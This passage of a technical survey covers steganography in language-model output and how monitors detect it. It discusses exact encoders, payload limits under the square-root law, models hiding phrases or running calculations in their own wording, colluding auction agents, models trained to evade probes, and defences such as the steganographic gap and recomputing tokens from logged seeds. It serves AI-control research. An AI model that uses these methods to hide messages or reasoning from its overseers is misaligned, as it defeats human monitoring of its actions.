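These results don't contradict the proofs, which assume exact arithmetic. A sender can fix the problem by using more precise numbers. In *STEALTH*'s encoder, the tokens that can never appear have a combined probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ at each step. A monitor would need about 70 million billion tokens of ordinarily sampled text to expect to see one of them.

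Rounding can also cause decoding errors, because the same model can produce slightly different probabilities on different hardware. Suppose the boundary between A and B is 0.5 on the sender's computer and 0.5001 on the receiver's. If the sender's number falls between the two, the sender writes B, the receiver decodes it incorrectly, and the rest of the message may be lost. The decoding error doesn't change the text, so it doesn't help the monitor detect the message.

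### Ambiguous tokens

An encoder chooses tokens, but the receiver gets a string of characters and has to divide it into tokens again. Suppose the encoder writes "an" followed by "other". The receiver's program may read "another" as one token, and from then on its tokens no longer line up with the encoder's.

One solution is to stop the encoder from writing tokens that could cause confusion, but this changes the probabilities. If those tokens have a combined probability of 2% at each step, removing them creates a divergence of −log₂ 0.98 = 0.029 bits per token, or 2.9 bits in a text of 100 tokens. An otherwise exact encoder would then leave a larger trace than arithmetic coding did in Yan and Murawaki's test.

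*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* finds that the tokens causing the inconsistency are rare and that the inconsistency is often temporary. Its solution is to check the tokens at every step, so it should affect fewer of them. Yan and colleagues still class it as a method that changes the model's distribution. Of the six solutions they compare, only SyncPool, from 2025, both preserves the distribution and rules out extraction errors caused by inconsistent tokenization. It hides fewer bits because it doesn't use the choice between tokens that could be confused to carry the message.

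*Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026) shows that a general-purpose encoder gains nothing by preserving only the probability of each string of characters and letting the tokens vary, even though the monitor sees only characters. If an encoder queries the model only about the text it has written so far, and has to work with every model that gives all tokens some probability, then matching the probabilities of the character strings also requires matching those of the tokens.

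Another option is to leave the text unchanged and have the receiver search for the right division into tokens. With SparSamp, the receiver can often detect a wrong division because it leaves no possible messages, and then goes back and tries another.

### Abrupt endings

If an encoder stops once it has hidden the last bit of a message, the text can end mid-sentence, as one of Yan and Murawaki's examples does after "the cards are supposed to be focused". Their matched test removed this clue by using texts of the same length with no hidden message.

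Equal length doesn't remove the whole trace, however. For a 128-bit message, range coding starts with an interval of size 2¹²⁸ and multiplies that size by the probability of each token. It stops by the time the size reaches 1, and usually not much earlier, so the probability of the whole text is usually close to 2⁻¹²⁸. An innocent text cut to the same number of tokens could easily have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

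A monitor who has the model and the prompt can calculate this probability. If many texts from one sender end just as they reach 128 bits, that is strong evidence of a hidden message, even though every token had the correct probability when the encoder chose it.

Yan and Murawaki discuss the stopping rule in their proof but dismiss it because, they argue, a detector can't efficiently calculate its effect without the encoder's internal state or details of the model. This is the weakest step in the proof, because researchers normally assume that a monitor knows the model. Their experiment couldn't settle the matter either, because its detectors were text classifiers that did not calculate the model's probabilities.

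When SparSamp finishes the message, it goes on sampling normally until the model ends the text. If the model ends the text before the message is complete, SparSamp continues the message in the next text. The endings therefore follow the same probabilities as in ordinary output.

### The square-root law

An encoder with a small flaw can still hide data safely if it hides little enough. Ker's work on large collections of images suggested that the safe amount grows only with the square root of the amount of cover material. In *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008), Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich found the same pattern in single images of different sizes. Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved this square root law in 2009 for covers in which each element depends only on the one before it, assuming the encoder's changes are independent.

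The Huffman code for the four tokens shows where the square root comes from. With this code, D appears 12.5% of the time instead of 5%. Suppose the encoder uses the code for only a fraction r of the tokens, chosen using the key, and samples the rest normally. D then appears with probability 5% + 7.5% × r. Halving r halves the number of extra D's and makes each D about half as strong a clue, so the divergence falls to about a quarter. For small r, the divergence is about 0.09 × r² bits per token.

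To keep the total for n tokens at 0.1 bits, the encoder needs

n × 0.09 × r² = 0.1, or r ≈ 1.05/√n

Each token it uses carries 1.75 bits on average, so the payload is about 1.84 × √n bits. An exact encoder can use every token and hides 1.65 bits in each.

| Tokens in the text | Share that the Huffman encoder can use | Payload with the Huffman code | Payload with an exact encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
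| 100 | 10.5% | 18 bits | 165 bits |
| 10,000 | 1.05% | 184 bits | 16,500 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,840 bits | 1.65 million bits |

Under the square root law, a sender using the Huffman encoder can hide only ten times as much data in a hundred times as much text at the same risk of detection. Language is more complicated than the covers in the 2009 proof, so the law is only a guide for text. But it shows why the difference between a very small divergence and none matters so much for a sender who writes a lot.

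An encoder that doesn't reduce its rate as the text grows does worse, because its divergence increases with every token. At 0.002 bits per token, arithmetic coding reaches a divergence of 0.1 bits after about 50 tokens. Even an exact encoder accumulates divergence if the innocent texts differ slightly from the model's output, because each token then adds a little evidence.

A deliberately imperfect encoder faces the same problem. Huang and colleagues suggest adjusting the distortion to the strength of the detector, and all three detectors they tested missed more than half of the stegotexts when the distortion was limited to less than 1% of the entropy. But a 1% limit that allows 0.9 bits of evidence in 25 tokens from Llama 2 allows 35 bits in 1,000. To stay at 0.9 bits over 1,000 tokens, the sender would have to lower the limit to about 0.026%.

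## Which detection assumptions survive an encoder that knows the monitor?

Most detectors depend on at least one of six assumptions: the monitor has samples of the hiding scheme, the scheme stays the same, the encoder imitates innocent text imperfectly, the monitor knows what innocent text looks like, the hidden message is long relative to the text, and the encoder doesn't know how the detector works. None of these holds against every encoder. The assumption of imperfect imitation matters most. It fails for a coding program that preserves a language model's probabilities, but it has mostly held in tests of models that hide messages through their own choice of words.

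### A coding program or the model itself

A coding program can pick each token using the payload, the key and a language model's probabilities. The model doesn't need to understand the task, so even GPT-2 will do. The security proofs for SparSamp and similar methods cover this arrangement.

A capable model can also hide a message without such a program. It receives the message along with an ordinary request and words its answer so that a receiver can recover it. Ordinary sampling draws each token at random, so the model can only make suitable words more likely. If a message depends on 32 word choices and suitable words have a combined probability of 90% at each one, all 32 choices come out right in 3% of answers. Raising that probability to 99% increases the share to 72%.

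The proofs apply here only if the model turns a secret key into random-looking numbers, has precise access to its own probabilities, and shifts them so that every token stays as likely as usual when averaged over all keys. A model that only favours words that fit the message meets none of these conditions.

The two arrangements can overlap. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found, in a very small set of trials, that a model with ordinary programming tools can build the coding program itself.

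### How well models hide messages in their own words

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether models could pass hidden messages and reason in codes, and whether a monitor noticed. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that models can reason in simple codes when told to, but do worse on more complex tasks.

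Tailor and colleagues reused its prompt and secret phrases in their 2026 study of three newer models. For each answer, a model got an everyday request, a phrase of one to four words, and one of six encoding rules, and had to hide the phrase in an answer that would look normal to a monitor. In a separate session, the same model tried to recover the phrase from the answer and the rule. The table shows how many phrases each model recovered from 400 answers per rule.

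| Rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of each sentence | 316 | 243 | 395 |
| First letter of every other sentence | 288 | 35 | 380 |
| Letter substitution | 152 | 286 | 350 |
| Base64 | 345 | 330 | 341 |
| Hexadecimal | 290 | 324 | 343 |
| Binary | 20 | 52 | 331 |
| All rules, out of 2,400 | 1,411 | 1,270 | 2,140 |

GPT-5.4 mini did badly with every other sentence mainly because 337 of its 400 answers had too few sentences. All three models are their makers' smaller, faster versions, so the results probably understate what the strongest models can do.

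The table also overstates how well the models hid anything. In 1,524 of the answers, the coded phrase appeared as a string of Base64, hexadecimal or binary, which are standard ways of writing computer data as plain characters. A scanner could search for such strings, though one might pass for a product number or part of a web link.

The receiver also corrects some encoding errors by guessing the intended phrase. When the researchers altered one letter of a hidden phrase, such as changing "media molds us" to "meeia molds us", Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases. A slightly faulty encoding can therefore still convey the message, although a search for the exact phrase would miss it.

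### Does the monitor have samples of the scheme?

A monitor can produce any number of samples of a published scheme by running it, but it can't do this for a scheme that a model improvises. Tailor and colleagues found such schemes in 706 of 7,200 answers, where the phrase appeared in patterns the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of the 706.

Checking for these extra patterns changed which model seemed to hide messages most often. Checks for the assigned rules alone confirmed a message in 49% of GPT's answers and 43% of Gemini's, the lowest share of the three models. Adding checks for the extra patterns raised Gemini's share to 71%, the highest of the three, while GPT's stayed near 50%. A detector built only for the assigned rules would have missed more messages from Gemini than from either other model.

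The receiving models recovered 946 phrases that did not appear openly in the answers and that even the wider checks could not find, even though the researchers knew each phrase in advance. These were about a fifth of all successful recoveries. Some may be faulty encodings that the receiver completed by guessing.

Conversely, in 168 answers the checks found the phrase but the receiving model did not. A failed decoding, even by the intended receiver, is therefore poor evidence that a text contains no hidden message.

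Samples of one scheme can still help detect another if both leave similar traces. The synonym detector by Wang, Du and Liu, trained only on T-Lex, also detected a code designed to preserve word frequencies. No number of samples helps against an exact encoder.

### Does the scheme stay fixed?

An encoder doesn't have to use the same pattern every time, and in the 2026 answers the pattern often varied without anyone asking for a change. Under the binary rule, one unspecified pattern appeared in about 150 of Gemini's 400 answers and a different one in about 160, though some answers may contain both. A detector for either pattern would have missed many of the messages Gemini wrote under the same instructions.

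Senders can also deliberately change methods. In the test of StegoGuard-LM, senders who did so after a failure delivered more bits, though the evidence for that gain was weak.

Switching to a new scheme is harder for the receiver than for the sender. Tailor and colleagues gave Gemini, GPT and Claude the same 158 answers that shared one unspecified pattern, nearly all of them written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 of the hidden phrases, GPT 19 and Claude 1. In a separate test with 72 answers, telling the models where and how to look raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. A new scheme may therefore be useless until the receiver learns about it.

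Rippin and colleagues studied whether models could agree on a scheme without contact. They asked each model 100 times per setting to plan a scheme for a partner and estimated how often two plans would match in every detail. For schemes meant to be undetectable, the estimate was zero for every model, although the models often chose the same general method.

Full matches are unlikely because two plans must agree on every setting. If they have six settings and a 70% chance of agreeing on each, they agree on all six only 12% of the time (0.7⁶). This protects a monitor only against models that haven't coordinated, because models that share files or have communicated before can settle the details in advance. Even without contact, a larger sample might have produced some full matches.

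An obvious way to test this is to run a detector against an encoder that keeps changing its code in response. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes such an experiment, in which the detector is always tested on a code it did not train on. Its results are placeholders, so it does not yet show how long a detector can keep up.

### Does the encoder imitate innocent text imperfectly?

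If a coding program exactly preserves the model's output distribution, and the innocent texts come from the same model with the same settings, a monitor may be able to detect hidden messages only through mistakes in the software.

Models still write noticeably worse when they hide messages in their own words. In one answer, Gemini had to distort a sentence to fit the hidden message, writing that a team's fans or owners (it is unclear which) are "now seen for their huge gains via huge news deals made now".

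Tailor and colleagues measured how visible this is. They gave a language model the request and the answer, but not the rule or the phrase, and had it rate the answer for suspicious content from 0 to 10. It rated these answers and also ordinary answers to the same requests from the model that wrote them, which makes this a much fairer test than one with human covertexts. On Gemini's answers with unspecified patterns, the AUROC was at least 0.93 for five of the six patterns, but only 0.72 for the other.

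Of the two patterns that Gemini used most under the binary rule, one had an AUROC of 0.98 and the other 0.72. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% would catch about 72% of the answers with the first pattern and 7% of those with the second. The two sets of answers were to partly different requests, which may explain some of the gap.

This assumption is still reasonable for the models tested, but it isn't safe to rely on. The low score came from a small model that wasn't trained for the task, and a more capable writer has more ways to phrase a sentence naturally around a message.

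### Does the monitor know what innocent text looks like?

A company that runs its own model can generate as much ordinary output as it likes, with the right prompts and settings. That gives it a good reference for detecting an outside program that distorts the model's probabilities.

A reference set of innocent text is less useful if the model itself may be hiding messages. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting innocent examples of a model's written reasoning is circular, because the monitor must already be able to tell which examples carry hidden content. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment because they decide when to ask for a hidden message, but a monitor can't avoid it when looking for messages that nobody asked for.

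A detector that ranks texts perfectly can still miss most hidden messages if its threshold is set using contaminated examples. Suppose 10% of the supposedly innocent texts carry messages, and the detector scores all of them higher than any clean text. The monitor sets the threshold to flag 1% of this collection, believing that to be the false-positive rate. Every flagged text carries a message, but the detector misses nine tenths of the texts in the collection that do.

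Using another model's output as the reference brings back the problem of mismatch, since normal reasoning differs a lot between models and training methods. Anwar and colleagues argue that looking for odd text also fails, because a hidden message can sit in normal prose and strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training. They cite the peculiar word choices in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which could be either a code or a quirk.

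### Is the payload large for the text?

Hidden messages are often large when a sender wants to move files or long documents, but many useful messages are tiny. Ghanem describes suppliers' AI agents that secretly agree on who should win each round of an auction. A written bid may run to hundreds of words, and naming the winner among eight bidders takes only log₂ 8 = 3 bits. At its stricter threshold, StegoGuard-LM missed nearly all messages of about that size hidden in synonym choices.

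An agent that sends three bits in each of a hundred auctions sends 300 bits in total, and a monitor may find a consistent trace by pooling the agent's bids.

Wilson and Ker (2016), in *Avoiding detection on twitter*, observed the square root law in tweets. Alex Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Hashing, Pooling and Coding* (2016), details the experiment, which varied the number of tweets from 20 to 200. Detection became easier when the total payload grew in proportion to the number of tweets, became harder when the payload stayed the same, and stayed roughly level when the payload grew with the square root of the number of tweets.

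Spreading the payload over more tweets also helped the sender. In batches of 100 tweets, the detector's error rate was 28% when the encoder could use every tweet and 24% when it had to fit the same payload into a random quarter of them.

For an exact encoder, the size of the payload does not affect the wording, as long as the text has enough entropy to carry it.

### Is the detector secret?

A monitor shouldn't count on its detector staying secret. Researchers publish detectors so that others can test them, and an encoder can train one of its own. In 2015, Wilson and colleagues published a detector for CoverTweet, a paraphrasing system for Twitter. A year later, Wilson and Ker revised CoverTweet's encoder to evade that detector.

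The original encoder treated every tweet separately, so about half the tweets needed a change to carry one bit each. The revised one looks at many tweets together and picks the combination of changes that does the least damage. Both the choice of which tweets to change and the choice of a new version carry information. Suppose the encoder changes 8% of tweets, and each has 255 alternative versions. The average payload per tweet is then

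−0.08 × log₂ 0.08 − 0.92 × log₂ 0.92 + 0.08 × log₂ 255 ≈ 1.04 bits

In the experiment, the encoder indeed needed only about eight changes per hundred tweets to hide an average of one bit in each.

Wilson compared four ways to measure damage:

- The simplest counts changed tweets, whatever the change.
- Another counts the words that differ.
- A third measures how much less probable the tweet has become.
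- The last measures how far the change moves the features that the published detector uses.

The detector's error rate (the average of its false-positive and miss rates) was 5% against the original encoder on batches of 1,000 tweets. Against the revised encoder, it was 22% with the simplest measure and higher with the other three, even though Wilson retrained the detector on the new stegotexts each time. The measure based on the detector's features protected the sender best. With it, the encoder made 18 changes per hundred tweets, more than twice as many as with the simplest measure, but each was less likely to be detected.

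Knowing the detector therefore helped, but the rise from 5% to 22% didn't depend on that knowledge. The simplest measure only reduces the number of changes, which would make sense against almost any detector. Keeping the detector secret would have prevented only the remaining gain.

These results are a best case for the sender, because Wilson simulated a perfect code instead of building one, and a real code would need more changes to the text. The retrained detector also kept its old features, and a monitor who designed new ones for the revised encoder might have done better.

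Revision did little for T-Lex, the older synonym program, because choosing the changes more carefully could not fix a poor list of synonyms. T-Lex's synonym sets don't overlap, so a monitor can list every version of a tweet that the program could have produced. The program usually replaces a natural word with a less natural one, and in 97% of altered tweets some other version on the list was more probable than the tweet itself. That was true of only 5% of unaltered tweets, so finding a more probable version provides log₂(0.97/0.05) = 4.3 bits of evidence that a tweet was altered. A detector that counted tweets with a more probable version had an error rate of 1% on batches of 100.

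More recent evidence suggests that keeping a monitor secret gives little protection. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) report that models trained to evade one kind of monitor also evaded another kind that was not used in their training. However, both monitors read the models' internal activity, not their text.

### What adapting costs the encoder

The most obvious drawback of safer hiding is low capacity. CoverTweet's safest version hid at most about two bits per tweet, so a 128-bit key would take 64 tweets. Wilson calculated that if every Twitter user hid data in every tweet, the whole site would carry only about 1.5 kilobytes of hidden data per second.

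That version also needed a person to reject clumsy paraphrases, which took about 2.4 minutes per tweet, or 40 hours for a thousand. The detector did little better than guessing on these tweets until it had them in batches of 50 or 100. But it had very little to learn from, only stegotexts from ten users, and Wilson thought this partly explained its failure. A language model could probably do much of the filtering today, so the work involved no longer protects monitors as it did in 2016.

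Transmission also becomes less reliable. In the 2026 test of three models, 11% to 47% of the phrases never reached the receiver. A sender can repeat a lost message, but each repetition gives the monitor more text to examine.

The models that Westphal and colleagues trained to evade monitors delivered 58% to 79% of their messages without error. Their average scores on general ability tests were 1 to 8 percentage points below those of the original models, but most of that loss came from teaching them to hide messages. Learning to evade the monitors lowered scores by only another 0.3 to 1.9 points, which is a weak deterrent. After Westphal and colleagues redesigned the detection test, they could detect all five models again.

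The main drawback of exact coding programs is the engineering effort they require. Yan and colleagues consider it an open problem to combine unchanged probabilities, error-free extraction and low computing cost. SyncPool comes close, since its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of candidate tokens. The remaining difficulty is therefore unlikely to stop a determined sender.

Retraining can restore detection only where a trace remains, and against the revised CoverTweet it worked only partly.

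A monitor can also benefit from waiting, because a sender cannot revise a text after sending it. Tailor and colleagues added their six new checks after they had collected the answers, and the share of answers in which they could confirm a message rose from 46% to 56%. A monitor who keeps old messages can do the same whenever someone discovers a new pattern.

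## What can a monitor learn from more than the text itself?

A monitor who can do more than inspect the text can catch some hidden messages that leave no statistical trace in it. One method measures which readers benefit from a text, and another recomputes its tokens from the model's recorded inputs. Two others examine the model rather than a particular message, one by training it and the other by reading its internal activity.

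### The steganographic gap

People usually hide a message because someone will act on it, so Anwar and colleagues define hidden content by its effects. They give the same text to two readers. The receiver can decode any hidden content. The sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who can't. Both then attempt a task with known answers, with and without the text:

usable information = score with the text − score without the text

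steganographic gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

The score can be any measure of success, such as accuracy. The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's usable information, which gives the share of the benefit that only the receiver gets. It is 0 if the text helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

Take the suppliers' agents that secretly agree on which of eight bidders should win an auction. The task is to name the winner in advance. Suppose the sentinel picks up a few open hints from the prices in the bid, while the receiver also decodes the hidden name:

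| Reader | Accuracy without the bid | Accuracy with the bid | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 12.5% | 95% | 82.5 points |
| Sentinel | 12.5% | 20% | 7.5 points |

The gap is 75 points, and the normalised gap is 75/82.5, or 0.91. The hidden message is only three bits long, but the gap is large because those bits are enough to solve the task. A long hidden document irrelevant to the auction would produce no gap.

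A monitor needs many texts to measure this gap. The gap combines four accuracies, and with 200 auctions and accuracies near 50%, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so the monitor could not tell a gap of 10 points from chance. A monitor can therefore use the method to judge a sender over a long period, but hardly to judge a single message.

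### Ciphers, codewords and tone

Anwar and colleagues tried the measure mainly on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The same model is both sender and receiver, because it writes the reasoning and then uses it.

In the simplest experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights wrote reasoning for maths problems, multiple-choice questions and a coin-tracking puzzle. The receiver got the original reasoning, while the sentinel, a copy of the same model, got a version with some words in Rot13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. As the share of enciphered words rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose from 0 to 1. This confirms that the formula behaves as intended, but the researchers had created the difference between the two readers.

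A second experiment used three models, two of which had learned codewords for the coin puzzle. One wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The third used no code.

| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Receiver's usable information | Sentinel's usable information | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 0.52 | about 0.04 | 0.92 |
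| Four | Two | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two | None | 0.50 | about 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Two | Two | 0.50 | 0.48 | about 0.04 |

The sentinel lacks two codewords in both middle rows, but the gap is more than twice as large when it knows none of the code. A monitor therefore has to measure how well a sentinel does, because the number of codewords the sentinel doesn't know isn't enough to predict it.

In the third, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs containing a secret trigger, and the readers had to find the trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller with a sentinel based on GPT-4.1 than with one based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that related models can partly read each other's ciphers, or that the newer model has stricter guardrails. If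 the guardrails are the reason, the measure treats refusal to decode as inability and overstates the gap.

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of sentinel. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so a sentinel given enciphered reasoning could still solve the maths problems, and the gap stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to say whether the same reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. A monitor who used only the maths task would therefore have concluded that the text hid nothing.

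A loan experiment shows a different limit. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from the summary alone. In the training data, Welsh applicants always got the loan and English applicants never did, but the model lost reward for mentioning nationality. It learned to write warmly about Welsh applicants and coldly about English ones. Its decisions matched the data about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the legitimate rule that income should exceed expenses. The sentinel and the receiver could both predict the decision from the tone with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap.

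These summaries are not steganographic by Anwar and colleagues' definition, because any capable model can use the tone. A loan officer who skims a few of them might still miss it. A gap of zero therefore rules out only content that the chosen sentinel can't use. The sentinel may also do better if it reasons for longer. When the researchers made it do so on the coin puzzle, it worked out the codewords more often and the gap shrank.

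### Can the gap reveal a perfectly hidden message?

Anwar and colleagues claim that a monitor can detect a hidden message from the receiver's behavior even when the encoding preserves the text's distribution, and their reasoning is sound. Such a text is useless as evidence to anyone without the key, but the receiver has the key and acts on the message. In the auction example, the gap would be 0.91 however the three bits were hidden in the bid. This doesn't contradict the security proofs, which assume a monitor who sees only the text.

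The experimental support is weaker. The main experiments use ciphers, codewords and tone, and none uses a perfectly secure encoder. The method also needs a receiver that the monitor can test, and such a receiver is hardest to get where perfect hiding is most likely. A model that reasons in code for its own use is itself the receiver, so the monitor can test it, but it normally lacks the encoding program and secret key that perfect hiding requires. Perfect hiding is practical when a program encodes a message for an outside partner, but that partner holds the key and has no reason to take the monitor's test.

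Without a reader who can decode the message, the monitor can't calculate the gap. A copy of the sender's model can serve as that reader only if it also has the key. In the auction example, a copy without the key would name the winner 20% of the time, just like the sentinel. The measured gap would be zero even though every bid carried a message, and the monitor might conclude that there were no messages. The monitor can watch what the real receiver does, but it can't rerun the same decision without the message, so it is hard to separate the message's effect from other causes.

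A receiver under the monitor's control could still deliberately do badly on the task or save the information for later. Anwar and colleagues think the first is difficult, because a receiver that ignored the text completely would look suspicious. To close the gap while still using the text, it would have to match the sentinel's score, which the monitor can make harder by keeping the sentinel secret or using several. Using several also helps avoid flagging innocent text, since a weak sentinel may benefit less from such a text simply because it is less capable. If the gap persists with stronger sentinels, a hidden message becomes a more likely explanation.

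### Recomputing the tokens

A company that runs a language model can check whether the model really produced the words sent to customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed such a check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* to detect an attacker who has taken over the server and hides the model's weights in its answers.

The check works because a starting number called a seed determines every seemingly random draw in sampling, so anyone with the same model, input and seed can repeat the draws. The company logs the input, output and seed of each response. A separate server then randomly selects responses from the log and recomputes which token the model should have chosen at every position.

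Recomputing the tokens from the recorded seed can expose even an exact encoder. In the earlier example, token B covers the line from 0.5 to 0.8 and D covers 0.95 to 1. Suppose the seed gives 0.62. Ordinary sampling picks B, but an encoder that shifts the number to send 011 picks D. Word statistics would not reveal the change, but a monitor that recomputes the choice gets B and finds the mismatch at the first token. The same check would also catch synonyms swapped in after the model had finished writing.

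Two honest runs don't always produce the same text, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. A draw of 0.79999 might therefore produce B on one machine and C on another, but rounding can't explain a D when the draw is 0.62, far from the edges of B's interval. Rinberg and colleagues sent thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's models and found that such differences were sparse and mostly occurred at a few positions in the text.

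An attacker can hide bits in these ambiguous positions by choosing whichever token suits the message. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token is, given the seed and normal rounding differences, and flag those below a threshold. This limits how much an attacker can hide. If a response can pass only when its estimated probability is at least 2⁻ʳ, then at most 2ʳ responses can pass, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and choosing among them conveys at most r bits.

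If the threshold allows 0.1 bits per token, a response of 300 tokens can carry at most 30 bits, and an attacker who tries to send 40 random bits succeeds at most about once in a thousand attempts. Llama 2's measured entropy is 3.5 bits per token, so without the check, an exact encoder could hide about 1,050 bits in the same response. The 30-bit limit applies even if the attacker's partner knows the seed, and Rinberg and colleagues prove tighter limits for partners who don't.

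The theorem doesn't guarantee few false alarms at such a threshold. Its formula for the false-positive rate gives a useful figure only if the threshold allows more bits per token than it takes to identify any token in the vocabulary, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A threshold that high puts no real limit on hidden data. The claim that the check is strict and raises few false alarms therefore depends on tests with ordinary responses.

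Those tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a Qwen model, the check cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result, under 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the rate applies to single tokens, a 300-token response with no hidden message would contain at least one flagged token about 95% of the time at a 1% rate, but about 3% of the time at 0.01%. A company could wait for several flags before raising the alarm, but that would let an attacker hide more without being detected.

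The protection also works much better against large thefts than against small messages. Half a percent of a terabyte a day is 5 gigabytes, enough for about 300 million 128-bit encryption keys. And if the company rechecks 1% of responses, an attacker who ignores the threshold once has a 99% chance of avoiding a recheck, while one who ignores it in 300 responses has only a 5% chance.

Rechecking is fairly quick because the verification server already has the complete response and can process all the tokens in parallel, typically three to ten times faster than the original server wrote them. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation would require less trust, but according to Rinberg and colleagues, they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

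The company must be able to trust the verification server and its copy of the model, and the log must be complete and impossible to alter. The attacker must have no way to predict which responses the company will check, and no other route for sending data, such as the timing of responses. The sender also must not control the seed. Otherwise, the sender could generate a thousand genuine responses with different seeds and send the one that happens to encode the message, and that response would pass the check.

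Software faults also cause mismatches, so a flag doesn't show that someone hid a message. The system is therefore useful for finding bugs, but someone has to investigate each flag. More importantly, the check can't detect a message that the model itself puts into its wording. If a model learned to name the winning bidder through its choice of synonyms, the trusted copy would choose the same synonyms, and every token would match.

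### Testing for the ability to reason in secret

For messages of that kind, a monitor can examine what the model is capable of. The most worrying case is steganographic reasoning, in which a model works through a problem inside text that appears to be about something else. Developers read chains of thought to check what their models are planning, and steganographic reasoning would defeat that check. In December 2026, *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani) tried to determine whether a given model has this ability by looking for transfer effects, which are changes in how a model handles one task after training on another.

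Any such test has to separate hidden reasoning from simpler skills that resemble it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares three skills. In messaging, the model hides numbers it was given in the prompt. In encoded reasoning, it reasons in an illegible code without trying to make the text look ordinary. In steganographic reasoning, it answers an ordinary question while keeping a running calculation in the formatting of the answer.

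With instructions and worked examples, frontier models were good at hiding numbers they were given. When they also had to calculate the numbers, they got the first few right and then did no better than guessing. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the models worked out the first steps internally and wrote down the results, without using the text to help them calculate. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, led to the same pattern. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights mastered hidden messaging in about a hundred training steps, but after 760 steps of training on hidden reasoning, it encoded only 69% of the values correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

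Training on correct examples worked better. The table shows how many steps six models needed to reach 95% accuracy when they had to hide a running total in bold and similar formatting.

| Model | Messaging | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not reached in 10,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not reached in 21,000 |
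| Inkling | 1,000 | Not reached in 2,000 |

Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps for every model. A model can thus have both component skills and still be unable to combine them, so a test that responded to either skill alone would raise false alarms. The time a model takes to learn hidden reasoning is not a simple guide either. Even among the models that succeeded, it took about three to twenty times as long as learning messaging.

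The outcome also depends on the visible task. In one version, the model had to pack items of different weights into a bag and list several attempts. The choice of attempts is arbitrary, so the model can use it to store intermediate results. GPT-5.5 did this after reading instructions and a few worked examples, and got 92% of the hidden answers right over 24 steps, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. The eight other frontier models failed. The Qwen model learned to do it in about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A monitor who tested only ordinary prose would have missed the ability in both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Schulz and colleagues point out that AI agents make many similar choices in their work, such as what to name the variables in a program.

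They also changed one value partway through the hidden notes to check whether the successful models were using them. Some models carried the error into all later values and others lost track, but beyond the first three or four positions none recovered the correct sequence. A monitor that can edit the text and let the model continue can run the same test on a suspected code without knowing what the code means. If an apparently meaningless change to the formatting changes the answer, the formatting probably matters to the calculation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the edited text may confuse the model simply by being unfamiliar.

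Schulz and colleagues tested the strongest models only with instructions and examples, the weakest of the three methods, because large training runs were too expensive. Those models' failures are therefore weak evidence of what a frontier model could learn under more training pressure.

Anthropic uses training in a different way, to look for codes that a model may already have developed. Its researchers collect a model's reasoning after reinforcement learning and have another model paraphrase it. They then train the original base model separately on each version. If it learns more from the original wording, that wording may contain useful information that the paraphrase removed. The method doesn't require a reader that can already decode the text, since the base model may learn the code during training. Anwar and colleagues, who describe the method, point out that it can miss a code if the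 code survives paraphrasing or the base model fails to learn it. It can also suggest a code where there is none, if the paraphrase drops an ordinary step of the argument.

### Access, cost and what each method misses

A monitor can also use a model's internal activity. Westphal and colleagues found hidden payloads with probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal values. Models trained against the probes evaded them, but changing the test inputs restored detection.

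| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
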